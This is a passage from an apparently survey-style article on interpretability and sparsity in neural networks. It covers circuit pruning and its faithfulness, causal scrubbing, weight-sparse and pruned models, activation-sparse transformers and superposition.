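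To block this effect, Drori recorded the full model's scaling factors on each batch of text and forced the pruned model to use them. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the model with one nonzero weight in 200, but worse in the model with one in 64. The worse result surprised Drori, who had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task and so could not rule out an unlucky choice. Normalization seems to partly explain why the circuits are so small, but freezing the scaling factors does not reliably make the circuits faithful.

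### What the criticism applies to

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says that the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. They also don't settle how bad the original pruning method is. Drori switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that freezing nodes at their averages would have been more faithful. Freezing them would also have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

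The criticism does not apply to some of the original evidence, such as the bracket counter's failure on long lists, which occurred in the unpruned model. It applies more to the comparison of circuit sizes, which consists entirely of pruning results. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

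Finding such a measure is hard. Drori switched off each node of the full model separately, ranked the nodes by the damage this caused, and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But the nodes missing from the circuits often had dense activations with no clear meaning, and Drori suspects they merely keep other activations in their usual range, much as a constant would.

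### Letting an adversary choose what to switch off

Another remedy is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit stay on, instead of switching them all off. Suppose node A contributes 1 to the right answer, B contributes 5 and C subtracts 5, so the full model's total is 1. A search for small circuits can keep only B, which gives a total of 5 and appears to explain the behavior with one node. But if the adversary leaves C on, the total falls to zero and the circuit fails. Keeping only A also fails, because the adversary can leave C on and switch B off. To pass, a circuit has to keep both A and B, because the total is then at least 1 whether or not C is on.

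*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out the principle behind this, which is that a part of a network is unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same when that part is removed completely, partly, or along with any selection of other unimportant parts. Nobody can try every combination, so the method samples them at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced the random samples with an adversarial search for the most damaging combination.

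They studied a dense language model with 67 million parameters and had divided its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces. The model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547 after the text `< u , v`. When everything outside the circuit was switched off, pruning found 14 pieces that made the right prediction. When an adversary was used, pruning kept 158 pieces, and the 14-piece circuit failed completely under the adversary's choices.

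Bushnaq and colleagues also checked the larger circuit against the full model. When they removed one layer's attention output pieces from the full model, the probability of `>` fell to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit of 158 while an adversary controlled everything outside it gave almost the same result, 0.021. In the usual test, which switches off everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1, wrongly suggesting that these pieces did not matter.

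When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding circuits, including those that use random ablation without an adversary. But an adversary that can choose a different combination for every input can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the researchers make it choose one combination for a whole batch of text.

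The growth from 14 pieces to 158 comes from one prompt in a dense model. The 16-fold gap would remain if circuits in sparse and dense models grew by similar factors, but it would shrink if sparse circuits grew by a larger factor.

### What causal scrubbing demands

An adversary can show that a circuit leaves something out. Causal scrubbing also tests what each part of the circuit means. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced the method in its 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing*. The tester starts with a precise hypothesis about what each node represents, then swaps activations in all the ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. The circuits of Gao and colleagues do not fully meet this standard.

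One claim about the string-closing circuit, for example, is that channel 460 records the type of the opening quote. If so, its activation on one double-quoted string should be interchangeable with its activation on any other. The tester makes such swaps together with random swaps of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, working back from the output to the input, and measures how much of the original performance remains. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, this means intervening on every connection in the network, inside the circuit as well as outside. The test also takes a lot of computation because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes.

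Explanations tend to score lower on this test than researchers might hope. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about how a small model checks whether brackets balance. These recovered between 72 and 88 percent of the model's performance, and the most detailed one scored lowest. A simple two-step account of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, the standard example of a circuit, recovered only 35 percent. Adding more paths to the account, such as one that lets the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86 percent.

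In early tests, Gao and colleagues found that even the requirement about irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than their own requirement. They defend freezing nodes at their averages by arguing that unusual activations should damage performance much more often than improve it. That is probably true of a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches through a huge number of circuits for the ones that perform best, so it can find the rare cases where unusual activations help. This happened in Drori's nonsense task, although there the nodes were set to zero instead of their averages.

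Passing causal scrubbing would not prove an explanation right either. If two features always occur together in the test data, the method cannot tell which of them a node represents. Redwood Research also gives cases in which a hypothesis scores well because it ignores a part of the model that works against the behavior, and suggests using an adversary as a possible solution. Drori thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later concluded that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale, and that interpretability research is not going to. The poor scores helped persuade him and his colleagues to give up this line of research.

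### One weight at a time

In a July 2026 study, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the problem of pruning by keeping the full model and switching off a single weight. They examined OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with 70 million parameters.

In their automated pipeline, a language model reads up to eight tokens on either side of each strongly affected token and writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, as short Python functions such as "the token is a digit". To score a rule, the pipeline switches the weight off everywhere and then restores it only where the rule applies. The share of the lost performance that comes back is the recovery. It then does the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, and calls the share that comes back the inverse:

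score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose switching off a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.00004 of this increase, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves 0.00038, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and 1 minus the inverse (0.95), so here it is 0.9. A weight passes if it scores 0.75 or above, and a rule may apply to at most half of all tokens. Without that limit, a rule that always applied would score a perfect 1.

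The researchers scored the best rule on the text from which the language model wrote it, then on one new sample, and finally on ten new samples, where the average had to be reliably high. The percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed fell at each step:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
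| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The rates depend a good deal on the choice of test. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 version of the study, reports that after one new sample the rates were 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same throughout, so the advantage of the sparse models is much better established than any particular percentage.

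Drori's pair of models also allows a rough count of the weights that remain unexplained. The sparse model has about 0.5 million nonzero weights and the dense one 1.4 million. If the rates in the last column held for all of them, about 48,000 weights in the sparse model would have a reliable rule and about 450,000 would not, compared with 21,000 and about 1.4 million in the dense model. Sparsity would then increase the explained share and reduce the number of unexplained weights, though a fair comparison would need two models of equal ability.

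Weights that matter more are easier to describe. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the average loss by at least 0.0001 can be described by a reliable rule. The model's performance also depends on the other three quarters, which have no reliable rule. Dense models have hardly any weights with an effect that large.

Some of these failures come from the form of the rules. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing rules to use context from eight tokens back raised the score to 0.83, but even these rules cannot depend on what a sentence means.

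The rules can also reveal details that a neuron's overall label omits. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Of its 20 most influential incoming weights, six respond to such verbs, three lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Explaining how the weights combine to produce a prediction still requires studying circuits, with a method that can tell whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

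## A vision model pruned after training

Weight-sparse training takes a lot of compute and has to start from scratch. Deleting most of the weights of a finished dense model takes far less compute, and the result might be just as easy to interpret. Engineers originally developed this technique, called pruning, to make networks smaller and reduce the compute needed to run them. For a long time, it was also the more reliable way to get a sparse network. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues found that networks trained naively with sparse weights from a random start generalize much worse than dense ones, though methods that let the connections change during training are an exception.

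In a 2020 forum post, a group of researchers described pruning a network with 26,432 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. They cut it to 539 weights, about 2 percent, and it still classified 90.5 percent of test digits correctly, down from just over 95 percent. But a graph of its whole computation had 1,173 connections and was hard to follow. They got a clearer picture by pruning only the later layers and displaying the weights of each first-layer neuron as a small image. Although this network kept 95 percent of its weights, they could see, for example, that ink in the middle of the picture stopped it from mistaking a 1 for a 0. They concluded that the number of remaining weights is probably not the best measure of readability.

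Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, put the same question to a much larger image classifier and measured the answer in five ways.

### Choosing which weights to remove

*DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) describes how the classifier was trained. The classifier is a transformer with 86.6 million parameters that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as zebra or church. It cuts the photograph into 196 square patches and handles each patch as a language model handles a token. One extra token collects information from the patches, and the model uses it to predict the class. The model's first choice is right about 84 percent of the time.

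Zhang pruned it mainly with Wanda, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed to shrink language models. Wanda gives every weight a score:

score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how large input j is over a set of sample data. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 50, and another of 1 on an input that is usually around 1. Magnitude pruning, the older method, deletes the 0.1 weight even though it contributes about 5 to the neuron, while Wanda deletes the other weight, which contributes about 1. Wanda compares weights separately for each output, so every output loses the same fraction of its incoming weights.

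Sun and colleagues used the method to remove half the weights of a language model with 65 billion parameters, without retraining, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 67.0 to 66.7 percent. Magnitude pruning lowered it to 62.7 percent.

After pruning the classifier, Zhang finetuned it for two passes through the training images, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy in the same way, to separate the effect of finetuning from that of pruning. The original model scored 83.7 percent, the finetuned unpruned copy 81.6 and the model with 70 percent of its weights removed 80.4, so finetuning accounts for about two of the three points lost. With 90 percent of the weights removed, accuracy fell to 61.5 percent.

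| Level | Measure | Original | Finetuned only | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity (higher is more modular) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | Telling one class from the rest (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE features | The same | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits | Percentage of all nodes | 15.0 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
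| Attribution maps | Advantage over random maps | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

### Modular weights without simpler decisions

Only the weights clearly changed in the hoped-for direction. Zhang treated each feed-forward layer as a graph of inputs, neurons and outputs, and used an algorithm to divide it into 12 groups with as little connection between them as possible. Zhang then measured modularity using the fraction of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group. The modularity score is the sum of these 12 fractions for copies of the layer with shuffled weights, minus the sum for the actual layer. The score doubled at 70 percent pruning and nearly doubled again at 90 percent.

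Most of this increase comes from where the zeros are. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left every zero in place, the figure was 0.33 with either 10 or 70 percent of the model's weights removed. It rose only at 90 percent, to 0.48.

Wanda's score also contains no information about classes, so the method doesn't push the weights for one class into one group. Suppose one group of neurons detects stripes and another detects legs, with almost no links between them. If the model needs both to recognize a zebra, the zebra circuit has to include both groups, however cleanly the layer divides. Each group writes its output to the residual stream, and later layers combine the outputs.

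### Neurons and features

For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block with the largest estimated effect on that class's score and measured how well each one separates images of the class from other images. By this measure, the pruned models' neurons look worse than the original model's, though those of the 70 percent model look slightly better than the control's. The control is the fair comparison, but the small gain over it reversed in DeiT-B, an older classifier of the same design, so the gain is weak evidence.

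Zhang also measured how widely a neuron's response spreads over the 1,000 classes. In the original model, the spread is equivalent to responding equally to about 25 classes. The equivalent number is about 30 in the control and at 70 percent pruning, and about 45 at 90 percent pruning.

These measures count a neuron as readable only if it is specific to one class, which is questionable. A neuron that responds only to fur is monosemantic, but it fires for hundreds of kinds of animals. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by counting the units that match concepts a person would recognize. In ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, the count stayed the same until they had removed more than 90 percent of the parameters, so by this measure pruning up to that point neither harmed nor improved interpretability.

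The SAE results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to trust. Features from the 70 percent model were a little less specific to a class than those from the control. But between 68 and 86 percent of the entries in the SAEs' dictionaries never became active, and the SAE for the 70 percent model reconstructed its activations less accurately than the others. Some of the difference may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the classifiers.

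### Circuits of the same size

A class circuit answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows an alligator. Zhang searched for the smallest circuit for each of 100 classes, using a method much like Gao and colleagues' but with precautions against the kind of failure Drori had found in it. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels. Circuits trained on labels could perform a task similar to Drori's nonsense task. When required to treat images of an unrelated class as the target class, they reached 92.9 percent accuracy using 19 percent of the original model's nodes. Zhang also prevented normalization from amplifying a weak signal when other nodes were off, and compared circuits that agreed equally well with their full models.

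Under these conditions, circuits in the 70 percent model contained a slightly larger share of the nodes than those in the original, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. They were smaller for only 31 of the 100 classes. The exact difference depends on details of the search. Without the restriction on normalization, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller, but the difference could be due to chance. Zhang found no reliable reduction in any of the checks.

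Counting weights instead makes the circuit look three times smaller after pruning, but only because pruning thinned out the whole network. A circuit in the original model includes about 23 percent of the 85 million weights in its blocks, or 19 million. In the model pruned by 70 percent, it includes about 24 percent of the remaining 25 million, or 6 million, which is still far too many to trace. The same effect could explain part of Gao and colleagues' 16-fold figure, but not all of it, since Drori's node counts also mostly favored the sparse models.

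### Putting the weights back

Zhang has good evidence that the search does not return arbitrary sets of nodes. If it did, finding no difference in their size would mean little. Zhang tested this on a model with 70 percent of its weights removed and no finetuning afterwards. For each class, Zhang put back most of the deleted weights inside the circuit found in the original model, at their old values. This restored about 3 million weights, or 3.6 percent of those in the blocks.

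Pruning hurt the American alligator class most, cutting its accuracy from 92 to 48 percent. Restoring the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92 percent. Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93 percent of the drop in the log probability the model gives to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, reversed at most 42 percent.

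To check whether the circuit simply contained the weights with the highest pruning scores, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside it, matched for layer and score. Restoring the weights inside the circuit undid 94 percent of the damage, compared with 8 percent for those outside. Choosing weights by importance scores computed separately for each class worked better than restoring the matched weights outside the circuit, but the best of these scores undid only 65 percent.

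The circuits in the original model thus identify weights that matter to a particular class. Zhang didn't repeat the test with circuits found in pruned models, so the evidence for those is less direct.

### A false gain in attribution maps

An attribution map marks the pixels that mattered most to a decision. The usual test of a map, called deletion, blacks out pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracks the probability the model gives to its answer. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a low average over the whole process counts as good. By this test pruning seems to improve the maps:

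| Model | Deletion score, real map | Deletion score, random map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| 70% removed | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% removed | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The random maps also improve, and by more than the real ones. A heavily pruned model's confidence drops when pixels are removed in any order, and at 90 percent pruning the real map is hardly better than chance. Pruned models are also more sensitive to changes inside the network. When a random tenth of the nodes are fixed at their average values, the original model keeps 76 percent of its accuracy, the 70 percent pruned model keeps about half, and the 90 percent pruned model keeps 2 percent.

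Greater confidence can also make a model's score misleadingly good. A companion test starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of importance, so a higher score is better. Finetuning alone raised this score from 0.60 to 0.71, largely because it made the model more confident in general. When Zhang divided each score by the model's confidence on the complete image, the results were 0.77 before finetuning and 0.79 after.

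### Sparsity during training and after it

Zhang's explanation for the contrast with Gao and colleagues is that a network can organize its computation around sparsity while it learns, whereas pruning deletes weights from a dense network's already organized computation. The classifier had little opportunity to reorganize during finetuning because it made only two passes through the data, compared with 400 in Touvron and colleagues' standard recipe, and no deleted connection could return.

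Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because other ways of making a trained model sparse do seem to simplify it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse without raising its loss. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information, so it is a different kind of sparsity from zeros in the weights.

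Yan and colleagues provide a closer comparison, between their sparsely factorized GPT-2 Small and a model they trained with sparse weights from the start. Both had about 68 percent fewer weights than the dense matrices, and their losses were almost identical, at 3.44 and 3.45. On two of four tasks, their circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, switching off the circuits damaged the factorized model's performance but did little or no damage to the model trained sparse. Factorization creates new units, whereas pruning keeps the existing ones. This difference may matter more than whether the weights become sparse during or after training, but nobody has yet compared factorization and pruning on the same model.

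Zhang's classifier is also less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. A neuron in the classifier starts with 1,536 connections, half incoming and half outgoing. On average it keeps about 460 of them at 70 percent pruning and about 150 at 90 percent, which is still plenty to serve several unrelated purposes. If only one weight in a thousand remained, as in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, it would keep one or two. Pruning can't easily reach that level, since the classifier has already lost a quarter of its accuracy at 90 percent. Zhang's results therefore can't separate the effect of adding zeros late from the effect of adding too few.

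The results also cannot separate the effects of the timing and amount of sparsity from the difference between images and text. Closing a string requires knowing only where the quote opened and which type it was. Telling an alligator from 999 other classes may require hundreds of visual cues, and if so, the circuit would be large in any network. Zhang proposes training the same classifier with sparse weights from scratch, which would keep the images and architecture the same. Training it with 70 percent of the weights at zero would isolate the effect of timing, and repeating this at much higher levels would show how much the amount of sparsity matters.

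## Language models in which only a few neurons fire at a time

Activation sparsity leaves the connections between neurons in place, unlike pruning and weight-sparse training. It requires only a small change to the function inside each feed-forward layer. However, early attempts showed that a model can satisfy a limit on active neurons without becoming much easier to understand.

### Neurons that suppress one another

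In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried making the neurons in a layer compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, scaled each neuron's value by a softmax, the calculation that attention uses to turn scores into weights:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a layer of four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost unchanged, while each value in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. No value shrinks to exactly zero, so the sparsity is only approximate.

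The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization step after the new function let models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters perform as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To measure readability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the text that activated it most, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as readable if a single rule covered at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the method raised the share of readable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. At 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with the method and 33 percent without it, but this gap could be due to chance because they tested only 60 neurons from each model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger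 models may represent subtler concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognize, but they could not rule out that the method works less well at that size.

The normalization step also allowed some superposition to return. The softmax shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but normalization enlarges it again when no single neuron dominates the layer. One of the researchers informally checked this by sorting about a thousand pieces of text that activated a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalization than before. This suggests that some features had moved into weak activations, which would not be reflected in a label based on the strongest ones. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that this had made them more pessimistic about their measure.

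### Sparse attention

Researchers had also hoped that sparse attention would explain a model's decisions. If a model classifying film reviews gives weight to only three words, those words are presumably the reason for its classification. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on two sets of film reviews and one of newsgroup posts, replacing softmax with functions that can give a token a weight of exactly zero.

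Meister and colleagues found no gain from sparse attention, because attention in these models weights the outputs of an encoder that has already processed the whole text, not the words themselves. In "not a terrible film", for example, the output at "terrible" may already contain information from "not". They measured how evenly the words of a text influence each output, on a scale from 0 (only one word matters) to 1 (all matter equally). The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with ordinary attention and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparse attention, so a single output still couldn't represent a single word. As attention became sparser, the weight on a word also became a worse indicator of that word's measured influence on the model's prediction.

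*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* later made attention sparse throughout a model. Its method gives every pair of tokens an on-off gate, then trains the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit. A model with 7 billion parameters kept only 0.44 percent of its attention links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In a sparsified GPT-2, nine attention heads explained 90 percent of the model's behaviour on a copying task, compared with 61 in the original. These results concern the size of circuits, not whether attention weights reveal which words matter, so they are compatible with what Meister and colleagues found.

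### Why one active neuron can still have two meanings

Anthropic's researchers eventually gave up on activation sparsity as a way to make neurons monosemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they even trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. Features can't be in superposition in such a model, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

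They explain this with a small example. Suppose that exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time, and that each calls for a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two:

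- fires for A only: average loss = ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82
- fires for A or B: average loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gives a lower loss than the neuron with one, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic.

However, the example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. Text contains so many rare features that a real model may never have enough neurons for all of them, but a wider layer should at least reduce the shortage. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had already reported that wider layers had more monosemantic neurons in networks that recover 512 features from 64 numbers. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the features had exactly one neuron each. These networks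 had no limit on how many neurons could fire, so a test of activation sparsity in a wide model has to separate the effect of sparsity from that of width.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran such a test. They trained small language models with five layers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feed-forward layer computes

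output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here x is the residual stream, which has 256 numbers per token, and V_in and V_out are the two grids of weights. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer has 256 × M neurons, where M is the width multiplier. The researchers trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (M = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and five levels of sparsity (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). They trained every model on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

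Most of the results come from the model with M = 32 and K = 8. At most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of its layers fire on a token, or about one in a thousand. Gao and colleagues let one in four fire in their weight-sparse models. No normalization step comes between TopK and V_out, so a feature cannot pass through as a weak activation the way it could in the 2022 models.

To score readability, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the text that activated a neuron most strongly and asked it to describe the neuron. Using only this description, it then had to say which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The averages for 100 random neurons per model were:

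| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The dense model of equal loss is as capable as the sparse one, but the sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer, and the extra neurons alone might have made it clearer. The model of equal width rules this out as the main cause. Widening the dense model raised the score by 0.06, which could be due to chance, and adding sparsity at the same width raised it by another 0.20. (Some researchers argue that neurons in large dense models are already mostly clear, which baselines this small cannot settle.)

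The score shares some of the weakness of the 2022 measure, because the test favours examples that activate a neuron strongly. For instance, one neuron fires on the colon or dash in phrases like "they saw something beautiful:", just before the story reveals what it was. It also fires on ordinary words such as "that" and "it", at a tenth of its maximum activation.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a clear concept for every one, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. But with a sample of only 20, as many as one neuron in seven could still be unreadable. The sparse model has 40,960 neurons, so one in seven would be more than 5,000, about as many as the dense model of equal loss has altogether. The sparse model almost certainly has a larger share of explained neurons than the dense one, but the sample is too small to show that it has fewer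 unexplained neurons.

The sparsity also does not extend to the whole model. Attention is dense, and the 8,192 neurons in each layer all write to the same 256-dimensional residual stream. Their outputs have to overlap there, so superposition can continue between the layers even if every neuron is easy to interpret.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it could make the prediction by itself. They used two ratios:

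F = P(answer with only the circuit's neurons on) / P(answer in the full model)

C = P(answer with the circuit's neurons off) / P(answer in the full model)

A sufficient circuit has an F close to 1, and a necessary one has a C close to 0. With 11 neurons, F was about 0.95 and C about 0.2. Some of these neurons respond to words such as "something" and "to", one tracks whether a character is hungry, and later ones promote verbs, particularly "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

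The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached an F of 0.95, and the median size was 12. Needing only 12 of 40,960 neurons is less remarkable than it may seem, because at most 40 fire on each token, or about 400 over a ten-word prompt. The researchers give circuit sizes only for the sparse model, so the results don't show how much smaller its circuits are than a dense model's.

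Some of the circuits also leave out much of what the model does. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but switching them off left the word with about 90 percent of its original probability. The full model evidently has other ways to predict it. As in Drori's tests, a small circuit that works by itself may not explain the full model well.

### The price in width

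Allowing fewer neurons to fire makes a model worse at predicting text, and widening it makes it better. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final loss of their 35 models:

L = c · M^α · K^β, with c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015

Both exponents are negative, so loss falls as either M or K grows. Doubling the width lowers it by about 2.6 percent, while halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1 percent. The formula also gives the extra width needed to make up for greater sparsity. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 divides K by 8 and raises the loss by about 3 percent. To cancel this, M has to grow by a factor of

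8^(β/α) = 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3

The researchers take this as a sign that larger models could be very sparse without losing ability. But the factor of 2.3 compares one sparse model with another. The factor is larger when the comparison is with a dense model, since the sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense one with 1,024. Even if the hardware skipped every zero in the second grid, the sparse feed-forward layers would need about four times as many multiplications as the dense ones, because the first grid still has to run in full.

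Very wide and sparse models also have many dead neurons, which fire on fewer than one token in a million. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9 percent of the neurons were dead, even though the researchers reset inactive neurons every thousand training steps. At M = 32 only 3.5 percent were dead, so they chose that model for the other experiments.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

If the theory of superposition is right, a dense layer imitates a much wider sparse one. Researchers can't check this directly in an ordinary language model because they don't know what the wider layer would look like. In the Sparse Transformer, the wide sparse layer is known, so Korznikov and colleagues started from that layer and made a dense copy of it. They used distillation, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs as the model's middle layer, which has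 8,192. The dense copy was fairly accurate, with an error equal to about 8 percent of the variation in the original's output.

For each sparse neuron, the researchers then measured which dense neurons were active when it fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of this activity. For a typical dense neuron, 80 percent of its links went to about 150 sparse neurons. The two figures are consistent, because if each of the 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 dense ones, each of the 1,024 dense neurons is used by 160 sparse ones on average.

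One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with nothing obvious in common. They promoted words for parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The mixing was also visible in the weights. The average of the weights of the sparse neurons linked to a dense neuron had a similarity of about 0.60 to the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

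This is direct evidence that compression turns clear neurons into polysemantic ones, and the features came from a model trained on text instead of being invented by the experimenters. The figure of 150 may be too high because up to eight sparse neurons fire at once, so a dense neuron that responds to one also appears linked to the others. The dense layer learned by copying a sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show that a dense model trained directly on text would have the same features to compress.

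The sparse layer can also be used to test other methods, because its true neurons are known. The researchers trained an SAE on the layer's outputs, using the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. The average similarity between a true neuron's output weights and the closest SAE entry was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even under ideal conditions, the SAE's entries were often poor matches for the model's actual neurons.

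### Beyond children's stories

The stories in TinyStories cover a narrow range of ideas. The neurons that Korznikov and colleagues describe respond to planning verbs, dizziness, stones, or a character who is tired from playing. The researchers acknowledge that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so the results don't show whether neurons for such things would be equally clear. The weak result for the 64-layer model in 2022 is a reason not to assume they would be.

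A model's clarity may not come from having more zeros, either. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small models trained on the same kind of stories with a rule that lets only the strongest units stay active. Their neurons became more specialized and their circuits more localized, but the models became less sparse overall.

The nearest test on more varied text makes the residual stream itself sparse. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 24 layers on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. All but the last two layers keep only 64 of the stream's 1,024 or 2,048 values and set the rest to zero. Each value responds to a narrower range of words than in a dense model, though partly because it is zero most of the time. One value responds to "work" in nearly every layer, and increasing it made the model write about engines and a power plant.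 Increasing another, which responds to numbers, produced an incoherent string of number words.

The figures Takahashi and colleagues report show that their models performed considerably worse than dense ones, although the researchers describe the performance as comparable. In the larger, 24-layer model, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64 to 33 percent, not far above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing.

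## Ordinary mixture-of-experts models: neurons, experts and routers

Researchers built most of the sparse models described so far to understand them. Companies build mixture-of-experts models to save computation, and usually don't try to make them interpretable. But if the theory of superposition is right, these models may happen to be easier to interpret anyway, because representing a feature in a rarely used expert takes little computation, which reduces the pressure for features to share neurons. Researchers can also use these models to run tests at a much larger scale, since several open ones have tens of billions of parameters.

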